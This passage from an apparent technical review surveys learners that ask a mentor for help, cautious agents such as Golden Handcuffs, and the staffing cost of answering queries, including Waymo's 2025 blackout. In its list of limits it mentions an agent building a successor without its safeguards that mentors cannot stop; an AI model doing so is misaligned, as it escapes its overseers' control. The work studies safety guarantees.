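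- The teacher's demonstration contains something that the agent's model predicts wrongly.

The model can only be wrong a limited number of times, so after a while only the second case remains.

Without a teacher, an agent may have to try an exponential number of settings to open the lock. With a teacher, it remembers which switches had the same position every time the lock opened. Each useful demonstration after the first shows that at least one more switch doesn't matter, so the agent needs at most n demonstrations for n switches, and only one if every switch matters.

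The agent asks fewer questions because it can make mistakes in episodes that restart, with a teacher checking every result. An imitator that must decide for itself when to ask for help lacks this protection. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, a later paper by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, moved partly back toward KWIK learning by replacing the agent's mistake-based learner with one that also has a KWIK component.

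### Asking when the margin is small

In selective sampling, the learner acts in every round and then decides whether to buy the label. It tries to keep its regret small, which is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of some reference rule. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* uses the true model's most likely action as the reference. Its algorithm, SAGE, takes the action its current model ranks first. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the top two actions. SAGE also calculates how far any model that still fits the purchased labels can be from the current one in this situation. In the simplest version, it buys the label if the margin is at most twice that distance, since a plausible model might then rank the actions differently.

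Suppose SAGE's current model predicts that the sales representative offers a discount 70% of the time, so the margin is 0.4. If other plausible models range from 60% to 80%, the distance is 0.14 (√2 times the difference of 0.1, because both actions' probabilities change), and SAGE doesn't buy the label. If they range from 50% to 90%, the distance is 0.28, and it buys the label.

For a list of N models, choose any margin level g and let T_g be the number of rounds in which the true margin is at most g. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

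regret ≤ g × T_g + ln N / g, and

labels ≤ T_g + E × ln N / g².

With a million models and a margin always above 0.2, the regret is on the order of 70 and the number of labels is on the order of 350 × E. The eluder dimension E is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each one can separate models that agreed on all the earlier ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 deterministic models that depart from the true one at different steps, E is 999. The limit on labels can therefore grow in proportion to N, even though the regret depends only on the logarithm of N. The paper proves that this kind of dependence is unavoidable for any learner with such a small regret, even if the margin is never small.

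Unlike the imitator, SAGE learns the representative's most common action and always takes it, so if she offers a discount 70% of the time, SAGE ends up always offering one. If she chooses by coin flip, the margin is zero and SAGE keeps asking for labels, as an entropy trigger would. Removing randomness can also help. For example, the plant operators wrongly open a valve 10% of the time, and SAGE would learn to keep it closed.

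RAVIOLI, the paper's imitation algorithm, applies the same rule to episodes of H steps with an expert who makes random errors. Its bounds depend on how often the margin is small along the path an error-free expert would take, even if the learner takes a different path. The paper also proves that learning only from recorded demonstrations by such an expert requires exponentially many of them in H. Roughly, this is because an expert who takes the best action 70% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only about once in 56 million attempts. Asking about individual steps avoids this problem. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, RAVIOLI matched learners that ask at every step while requesting far fewer labels.

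The paper extends the method to several experts, each reliable in different situations, such as chess players who are strong in openings or in endgames. The learner then competes with a combination of their advice that does better than any single expert.

These results, like most theory of interactive imitation, assume that the true model is on the list. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) drops this assumption. It uses a bound from the DAgger work, in which the learner's extra cost is at most uH times the sum of two terms, where u is again the most that one wrong action can add. The first term shrinks as the learner trains, and the second is the rate at which the best available policy still disagrees with the expert. If H = 100, u = 2 and the disagreement rate is 1%, the bound still allows an extra cost of up to 2, however many labels the learner requests. The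 algorithm also needs samples from a distribution that covers every situation any candidate policy might reach, which is hard to supply in a world that never restarts.

### Buying labels at random

In label-efficient prediction, a learner has N models, none of which is assumed to be right, and can ask for at most m labels over T rounds. Helmbold and Panizza proposed the problem. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the regret, which here is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best single model in hindsight.

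Their learner, as the textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi presents it, flips a biased coin in each round and buys the label with probability m/T. Whenever it does, it reduces the weight of each model according to its loss, and multiplies the loss by T/m to make up for the rounds without a label. It chooses a model to follow at random, in proportion to the weights. The expected regret is at most

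T × √(2 ln N / m).

With 1,024 models, a million rounds and 10,000 labels, this is about 37,000 extra mistakes, or 3.7 per hundred rounds. With a label in every round, it would be about 3,700. The regret per round depends on the number of labels, not on T, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

In the worst case, no cleverer choice of rounds does much better than asking at random. Suppose each outcome is the toss of a coin that lands heads either 50.25% or 49.75% of the time. Every toss is equally informative, and 10,000 tosses are too few to tell reliably which coin it is. A learner that settles on the wrong side is wrong half a percentage point more often than one that settles on the right side. This argument gives a regret of at least 0.14 × T/√m, or 1,400 extra mistakes here. The general lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, with a smaller constant.

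Choosing which rounds to buy labels in does help in easier cases. Castro and colleagues looked for the lowest probability of buying a label that keeps the guarantee of a learner that buys every label. If models with a share x of the total weight predict 1 and the rest predict 0, this probability is close to 4x(1 − x) in long runs. The learner always buys a label when the weight is split evenly, 36% of the time when a tenth of the weight dissents, and 4% of the time when a hundredth does. If one model is better than every other by a fixed gap in each round, the number of labels bought over T rounds is roughly √T divided by the square of the gap, or about 25,000 for a million rounds and a gap of 0.2.

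For models that predict with certainty, x(1 − x) is the ensemble variance, so this result justifies the variance trigger theoretically. But the justification concerns the total number of mistakes. When a single model with 1% of the weight disagrees with the rest, the learner asks one time in 25, while the imitator asks every time if α is small enough. The learner also asks only after it has acted, so the label it requests comes too late to prevent the mistake.

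Regret is also a poor measure for imitators, because it compares the learner with the best model on the situations that actually occurred, not on those that would have occurred with that model in charge. For example, a travel agent program that lost all its clients in the first week would have very low regret if it then correctly predicted that nobody needed a restaurant.

In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner may ask k times which action is best before it acts, as in a query to the demonstrator. If it gets no other feedback, its regret is at most twice the smaller of T × √(2 ln n / k) and T² × ln n / k², where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of actions. With a million rounds, 1,024 actions and 100,000 questions, the limit is about 1,400 mistakes, compared with 12,000 for labels that come after the action. With 10,000 questions, the limit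 is no better than for labels that come after the action. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) separates the two benefits of a question, avoiding a mistake and getting a label. Its learner can predict 0, predict 1 or abstain, and decides independently whether to buy the label.

### Choosing which situations to ask about

In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) let the learner practise in a simulator and choose individual situations in which to ask the expert for the right action. They showed that imitation can reuse ordinary methods for choosing informative examples, and that it can need far fewer labels than learning from complete recorded demonstrations. Their practical version did well in four test domains compared with several alternatives.

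As a rough example of the saving, suppose the expert follows a separate cutoff at each of 100 steps, such as "offer a discount if the order is larger than this". To keep the expected number of mistakes per run to 0.1, the T²ε bound requires an error rate of at most one in 100,000 per step. Learning a cutoff that precisely from recordings takes on the order of 100,000 examples per step, or ten million in all. A learner that can choose which order sizes to ask about can repeatedly halve the range where the cutoff could be, which takes about 17 questions per step, or 1,700 in all.

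An agent in a world that never restarts can't do this, because it can only ask about the situation it is in.

### A price on each expert call

Réveillard and colleagues score expert calls and mistakes on the same scale. Their system receives questions from users, each represented as a point in d-dimensional space, and must choose the right answer from a fixed set. It can either call an expert or guess without being told whether the guess was right. In their experiments, a correct guess earns 1, an expert call loses 1 and a wrong guess loses 10. A call therefore scores 2 less than a correct guess, and a wrong guess scores 11 less, so guessing has the higher expected score when the chance of being wrong is below 2/11, or about 18%.

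Their cautious algorithm assumes that the questions with a given answer form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The system can then safely give that answer to any new question that lies between questions the expert has already answered that way. It asks the expert about all others, so it never gives a wrong answer.

In one dimension, each answer covers an interval, and the system calls the expert only if a question falls outside the range it has seen for that answer. The latest of n questions in an interval is the smallest or largest of them with probability 2/n. Summing this over T questions gives at most about 2 ln T calls per answer, or 276 in total for ten answers and a million questions. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in one dimension.

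In d dimensions, the regret can grow as fast as the d-th power of ln T, and the regions cover little of the space until the number of questions is exponential in d. The language models in the experiments turned questions into points in 784 to 4,096 dimensions, so the cautious algorithm would nearly always call the expert. A second version guesses if a question is sufficiently closer to one answer's region than to any other. It makes some mistakes, and Réveillard and colleagues have no regret bound for it.

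The method was tested on Quora questions, sorted into 1,103 groups that can each share an answer. It had lower regret than the three alternatives, and its regret grew more slowly than the number of questions. Regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of questions for a method that called the expert only in an initial phase and for another that never called the expert after a short start. The best settings allowed a lot of guessing.

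The guarantees require the questions to be independent draws from one source. If an adversary chooses them, every algorithm has regret proportional to T. For example, the questions could be points on a line, with one correct answer on each side of an unknown boundary. The adversary always asks about the midpoint between the nearest known examples of the two answers, so each time the system has to call the expert or guess with a constant chance of error. The enumeration algorithm's limit of N − 1 does not help here, because a line has infinitely many possible boundaries.

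An imitator's earlier actions affect which situations it faces, so it can't assume those situations are independent. Instead, its list of models must include the true one. The table compares the approaches for N equally weighted models, so w = 1/N.

| Approach | Main assumptions | What the theory counts | Dependence on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | Truth on the list, no noise, label after every round | Mistakes | log₂ N |
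| KWIK enumeration (Li and colleagues) | Truth on the list, no noise | "Don't know" answers, with no mistakes allowed | N − 1 |
| KWIK with k mistakes (Sayedi and colleagues) | Truth on the list, no noise, label after every round | "Don't know" answers | (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) |
| Selective sampling (SAGE) | Truth on the list, noise allowed | Regret and labels | ln N for regret, up to about N × ln N for labels |
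| Label-efficient prediction | None about the truth | Regret for m labels | √(ln N) |
| Active imitation (Judah and colleagues) | Restarts and a simulator | Labels | That of the active learning method it uses |
| Priced expert calls (Réveillard and colleagues) | Independent questions, convex regions | Loss from calls and wrong guesses | No finite list; grows with the number of answers |
| Bayesian imitator | Truth on the list, noise allowed, no restarts | Sum of the cubes of the query probabilities | N⁴ in the proved bound, at least N − 1 in the worst case |

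## Reward-seeking agents that hand control to a mentor

A reward-seeking agent receives a numerical reward after every action and looks for the policy that earns the most. It can do better than a human demonstrator, whom an imitator can at best match. But it normally has to try an action to learn what the action does, and some actions cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two possible worlds. In the first, one action earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a trap, a state in which the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot do well in both, whatever its learning rule.

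A mentor who knows the safe action solves the problem by demonstrating it once. The agent only has to avoid disasters that the mentor would avoid, and doesn't have to act like the mentor.

### Inferring safety from the mentor's habits

Kosoy's agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds and how the mentor chooses actions. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes a best long-run action with probability greater than p, which may be small. Any action the mentor might take is therefore safe.

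The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, and then draws again. It drops every hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action the agent is about to take, the agent lets the mentor act instead and learns from the mentor's choice.

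At each of these handovers, hypotheses with a weight of at least η predict that the mentor never takes the action, while the hypothesis the agent drew, which also has a weight of at least η, gives it a probability above p. The mentor's choice therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty, on average, by an amount of order η × p. The uncertainty starts at ln N, so the number of handovers is at most of order ln N/(ηp).

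This looks logarithmic in N, but η can't stay fixed as N grows. Kosoy's limit on the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is about ηN. Keeping that small requires η to be well below 1/N, which makes the factor 1/η larger than N. The imitator has the same difficulty with α, which has to be well below w.

The agent discounts the future, so a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now. The horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. When η is tuned to the horizon, Kosoy's upper limit on handovers grows as the fourth root of the horizon, and the upper limit on the share of reward lost relative to the best policy shrinks at the same rate. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the limit on handovers is ten times higher and the limit on relative loss is a tenth as high.

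The mentor does not need to perform well. In an environment without traps, even a mentor who acts at random satisfies both assumptions, and the agent still approaches the best possible reward. But the result covers only finite numbers of states and hypotheses.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) dropped both restrictions. Its pessimistic agent, the source of the imitator's minimum rule, keeps one posterior over world models and another over mentor models. The agent takes world models in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across these models. A plan's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

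Suppose three world models have weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. A routine plan has value 0.6 in all three, and a new plan has value 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the last. The new plan's average value is 0.855, so an ordinary reward maximiser adopts it. The pessimistic agent also adopts it if β = 0.9, because the two heaviest models have a combined weight of 0.95, which is enough. If β = 0.96, the agent must also consider the last model, where the new plan has value 0, so it keeps to the routine.

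Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs another way to discover better plans. At each step, it samples one world model and one mentor model according to their posterior weights and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It then adds a random positive number to the worst-case value of its own plan. If the mentor's value is higher than this sum, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the random number is drawn evenly between 0 and 2, a worst-case value of 0.6 and a mentor's value of 0.8 lead to a handover 10% of the time. The agent also hands control to the mentor whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

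Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of a handover tends to zero and that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, but neither result includes a rate of convergence. They knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the release of a toxic gas. It relies on a copy of the true world model that gives a reward of 0 forever once the event has happened. Copies of this kind also keep the imitator's query bound high. Until the event happens, the copy's weight is a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the copy is among the models the agent plans against, so any plan that would cause the event at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent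 then chooses another plan or hands control to the mentor.

By the share-price argument behind Theorem 2, the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far. With w now standing for the prior weight of the true model of the world, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

The event only has to be simple enough for a model on the list to detect. Nobody has to describe it in advance or recognise it when it happens. But β has to be extremely close to 1. If c is one in a million and w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to plan against all but a hundred-billionth of the total weight.

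This agent does not become an imitator, however cautious it is. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. For every β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer can eventually distinguish it from the mentor.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar caution by changing the range of rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The agent maximises the ordinary average over all its models. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose, which explains the name. At step t, it works as follows:

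1. If a mentor is in the middle of a scheduled turn, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect from acting for itself. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes the step.
3. With probability t^(−1/3), a mentor chosen at random instead begins a scheduled turn of ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

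A small doubt is enough to make the agent hand over control for safety. If the agent assigns probability x to receiving a reward of −L forever from now on, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × x. With L = 999, it hands over as soon as x reaches one in 500.

The scheduled turns show the agent what the mentors can achieve by acting in ways it would not try itself. In the first T steps, these turns take up an expected total of at most T^(2/3) × ln T/(4(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, this bound exceeds T until T reaches about 100 million. It falls to half of all steps at a billion and 7% at a trillion. The schedule does take up a large share of the time in practice. At step one million, the agent has a 1% chance, on each step when no turn is under way, of starting one that lasts 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time.

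In return, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's expected reward nearly matches or exceeds that of the best mentor with a non-negligible chance of being selected. The 2020 agent had only one mentor and lacked such a rate.

### Why the number of safety handovers is logarithmic

If the real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the agent's value is −1 or less, over an unlimited lifetime, is at most

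(L/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/w).

With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 10⁻⁶, this is 1.4 million steps. With w = 10⁻¹², the number of steps doubles. For the imitator, the same change in the demonstrator's prior weight multiplies the constant s in Theorem 1 by 10²⁴ at the same accepted risk.

The proof bounds the agent's total doubt. Let x be the probability that the agent's mixture gives to a negative reward at the next step. The real reward is not negative, so a corrected mixture that rules out negative rewards would have given the observation a probability about 1/(1 − x) times as high, a gain of at least x in log-probability. On average, the corrected mixture's total log-probability can't exceed that of the true distribution, which by dominance exceeds the original mixture's by at most ln(1/w). The values of x over the agent's lifetime therefore add up to at most ln(1/w) on average.

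For a reward k steps ahead, the same argument gives k × ln(1/w). The agent's value can fall to −1 only if L times the discounted probability of negative rewards is at least 1, so each handover uses up at least 1/L of the budget. Summing over k with discounting gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The imitator cannot limit its queries this way, because a single model with a tiny weight can trigger a query, and the answer may remove only that model. The Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to the mentor only when the models that predict disaster have enough combined weight, and when no disaster comes, they all lose weight at once. Suppose a model with a thousandth of the weight predicts a reward of −L forever from the next step, and all the others predict a reward of 1 forever. The agent's value is 0.999 − 0.001 × L. With L = 99, this is 0.9, so the agent acts. It hands over control only if L is at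 least 1,999.

The agent also sees an observation and a reward after every step, whether it or the mentor acted, so unlike the imitator, it keeps learning without taking up the mentor's time.

The bound is logarithmic in 1/w only if L is chosen independently of w. If the designers wanted any model with as much weight as the true one to be able to stop the agent, L would need to be about 2/w, and the bound would be of order (1/w) × ln(1/w).

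A logarithmic bound can also be very large, because w is the weight of a model of the whole environment, including everyone in it. Even if that model were only 10¹⁴ bits long, Christiano's guess for a single person, the bound with the same L and γ would be about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps.

### Leaving new events to the mentors

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee assumes that the list of models contains every program that computes an environment. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether an event E has just occurred. There is a constant C such that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never causes E by its own choice until a mentor has caused it.

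This again follows from the copies, which here switch to −L forever once a short program detects E. Each copy is only about K(E) bits longer than its original, so together the copies always have at least a fixed share of the total weight, whichever model is true. The guarantee therefore holds with certainty and does not depend on w, whereas the 2020 guarantee is probabilistic and weakens as w falls.

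Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the designers need, and so doubles the limit on safety handovers. If K(E) + C is 30, L has to be about a billion. With γ = 0.99 and w = 10⁻⁶, the limit is then about 1.5 × 10¹² steps.

The protection weakens when mentors repeat an event. The agent can cause the nth occurrence only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L/2^(K(E) + C). If L/2^(K(E) + C) is 1,000, the first 36 occurrences must all come from mentors, but the 37th may come from the agent. If a mentor made the same mistake every week, the protection against that mistake would run out after 36 weeks.

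Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits:

- The agent is not computable. A version that guards only against events that a program can check quickly would be computable, but still very slow.
- The agent cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones. If an outcome takes more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never reach it.
- The guarantee is useful only if the mentors never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created.
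- The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes over might be unable to stop it.

They also say that experiments are needed to show whether designers can find a value of L that makes the agent both safe and useful in real tasks.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

All these agents need a posterior over possible worlds, which is usually too hard to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of similarity between situations. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the probability of avoiding it altogether is the product of the payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the probability of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is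 only 0.37.

Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's, and the goal is for it to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They proved that, with this assumption alone, an algorithm's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero, meaning that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

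The proof uses random points between 0 and 1 as inputs and divides that interval into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and the safe action varies between sections without any pattern. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. If the constant is 1, a wrong guess has an average risk of one in 40,000. Over 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent survives about once in 77,000 runs.

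This mentor is impossible to learn, because the answer in one section gives no information about the answer in the next. The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are never catastrophic. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the policies in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination.

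Under this condition, their algorithm chooses a policy to follow by label-efficient prediction, with the mentor supplying the labels at random rounds. These labels limit how many mistakes the agent makes. Before acting, the agent looks through the earlier inputs it asked about because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one for which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor. This check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

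For inputs with n dimensions, the total regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1, these bounds are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6). The total risk that the agent adds and the share of rounds in which it asks a question therefore tend to zero as T grows.

### When actions change what comes next

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that seeks reward in a world where its actions determine the next state and nothing resets. They define regret as the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and the agent's own total. If one early mistake takes the agent into a state of zero reward that it can't leave, while the mentor would have earned 1 at every step,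 its regret is close to T.

Many results instead compare the two from wherever the agent is now, and an agent stuck in a trap meets that standard perfectly. The performance results for the 2020 agent and for Golden Handcuffs are of this type, so the claim that those agents stay out of traps depends on their separate safety results.

Plaut and colleagues showed that any algorithm that solves the catastrophe problem also works here, with at most T + 1 times the regret. The payoffs in the catastrophe problem can represent the chance of reaching any set of states. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, the same behaviour must be safe for all of these sets, which keeps the agent's states close to the ones the mentor would reach.

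The factor T appears for the same reason as in the T²ε bound for cloning. But here the total chance of a harmful departure shrinks as T grows, so the regret grows more slowly than T. The regret and the number of questions are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants as well, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is as follows.

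| Dimensions (n) | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent needs so many questions because they have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded data from the mentor could replace many of these questions. Their algorithm also needs to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs that nobody has built.

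Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one can handle infinitely many states and doesn't need a posterior. But it is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward.

### What an agent can do without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round, it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

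Suppose that every input is at distance T from the familiar situation. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − T in a bad one. For T = 1,000, committing once in the bad world loses 999, while abstaining for all 1,000 rounds in the good world gives up 1,000. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in such cases. A mentor who knew which world it was would resolve the uncertainty with one answer, by committing in the good world or abstaining in the bad one.

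Their algorithm therefore experiments only near the familiar situation. It always abstains when an input is further than ln T from that situation, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this distance is about 14. The algorithm divides the region within this distance into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there loses on average. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the regret grows more slowly than T. The upper bound on the regret is the sum of a term of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and T times the probability of an input outside the region. The second term covers the reward the agent may miss because nobody can tell it that a distant situation is safe.

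The model contains no traps, meaning states the agent cannot escape. Each loss is finite, so a long enough run can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut say that traps are a case for other models to cover. The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is not true for a robot halfway through an operation.

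## What each question costs the people on call

Every guarantee for an imitator that asks for help depends on somebody being there to answer. The number of people its questions keep busy at any moment is

people busy = copies × decisions per hour × query rate × minutes per answer / 60.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an imitator, each copy makes 60 decisions an hour, and a person takes two minutes to answer a question. At a query rate of 1.5%, about what Cohen and colleagues measured in their simulated travel agency, the copies ask 900 questions an hour and keep 30 people busy. If people made all the decisions themselves at one a minute, the company would need 1,000 people.

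At the simulation's rate of about 4% for steps that required a decision, the copies would keep 80 people busy.

Even at the lower rate, more than 30 people would have to be on duty, because questions arrive unevenly. If questions come at random moments and answer times vary randomly around an average of two minutes, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 1.6 minutes with 31 people and about four seconds with 36.

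People also have to staff those 36 seats day and night. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next. They average 42 of the week's 168 hours, so each seat takes four employees and 36 seats take 144, not counting holiday cover.

A single copy of the imitator keeps a person busy for only 1.8 minutes an hour, but she has to be available the rest of the time. The saving depends on how much other work she can do between questions.

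### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the clearest staffing figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, compared with 28 copies per seat in the example above. Some of the cars are parked or charging, so each assistant covers fewer active cars, but Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. The fleet gives over 400,000 rides a week, so that is less than 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for a request.

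Waymo keeps exchanges short by having its cars ask for advice on a specific point instead of handing over the steering. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the human assistant then takes the next request, often from a different car. The car keeps driving while it waits, and according to Waymo's letter to Markey, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

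Cohen and colleagues' imitator cannot stop waiting for the demonstrator's answer and choose an action itself. If it did, it would take some actions more often than its minimum rule allows, and perhaps more often than the demonstrator would.

Outsiders cannot work out how often driverless cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' replies to its questions, states that all seven refused to disclose the rate. Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen over time.

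Motional, another of the seven, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. As a system learns, the questions that remain are the unusual ones. If those take longer to answer, the total workload falls more slowly than the query rate.

### When the questions arrive together

An untrained imitator in the travel agency queries the demonstrator in 80 of every 81 decisions. If a company started 1,000 untrained copies at once, each making 60 decisions an hour, it would need about 1,975 people to answer them. Copies that share their answers learn much faster than copies that learn alone, but at the first decision there are no answers to share yet. About 988 of the 1,000 would ask then, which is twice as many questions as a single imitator asked in a whole simulated run. A company can avoid most of this load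 by starting with a few copies and adding more as the query rate falls.

When something happens that the top models disagree about, all the copies that share those models and encounter it ask a human at the same time. Theorem 1 allows this because it limits the total amount of querying, not when it happens.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 copies are in such a situation and need an answer for every decision. The 36 people on duty can answer 18 questions a minute, so each of the 200 copies gets an answer about once every 11 minutes, and nobody is left to answer the other 800.

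On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator that the cars wait until somebody answers. This worked well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

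Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

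Emergency services and public transport were also affected. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car was in its way, and a public transport vehicle that lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, which had made the cars ask for help and had also raised the number of emergency calls by about 40%.

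Extra assistants might not have cleared the streets quickly either. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so somebody may have had to release them in a particular order. That is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives every car there the same information and reduces requests. Copies of an imitator that share answers would get some of this benefit automatically, as long as their models generalize from one dark signal to another.

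### Tasks that cannot wait

The theory leaves out the time spent waiting for the demonstrator, because a step does not end until they have acted, however long that takes. This is realistic for an email, but for a car at a junction, standing still is itself an action that other drivers react to.

Designers can give the system a default action in case nobody answers. Aurora's trucks, for example, make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. But the guarantees don't cover a default that the demonstrator did not choose. Such a default can happen as often as questions go unanswered, so it is not subject to the limit of 1 + θ on how much likelier an action becomes when the imitator is in charge. Its safety then depends on how well the designers judged, in advance, situations unfamiliar enough to trigger a question.

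Operators can also reduce the number of copies. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. This works only if the operators act early. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, and the city received most of its reports of stopped cars after that, between 6 and 8 p.m.

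### Picking up a task in progress

Part of each answer's two minutes goes on finding out what is happening. Robotics researchers measure this separately. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on a supervisor as

burden = number of switches × (delay per switch + actions per intervention).

The delay covers both taking control and giving it back. In the formula, it is measured in time steps so that it can be added to the number of actions the person takes.

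In a test of four methods, ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a peg. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger ask for help based on predicted errors, while ThriftyDAgger asks when the situation is unfamiliar or the robot seems unlikely to finish the task. With these three methods, the participants played a card-matching game between requests. With the fourth, HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and decided when to step in. Each test lasted 350 steps.

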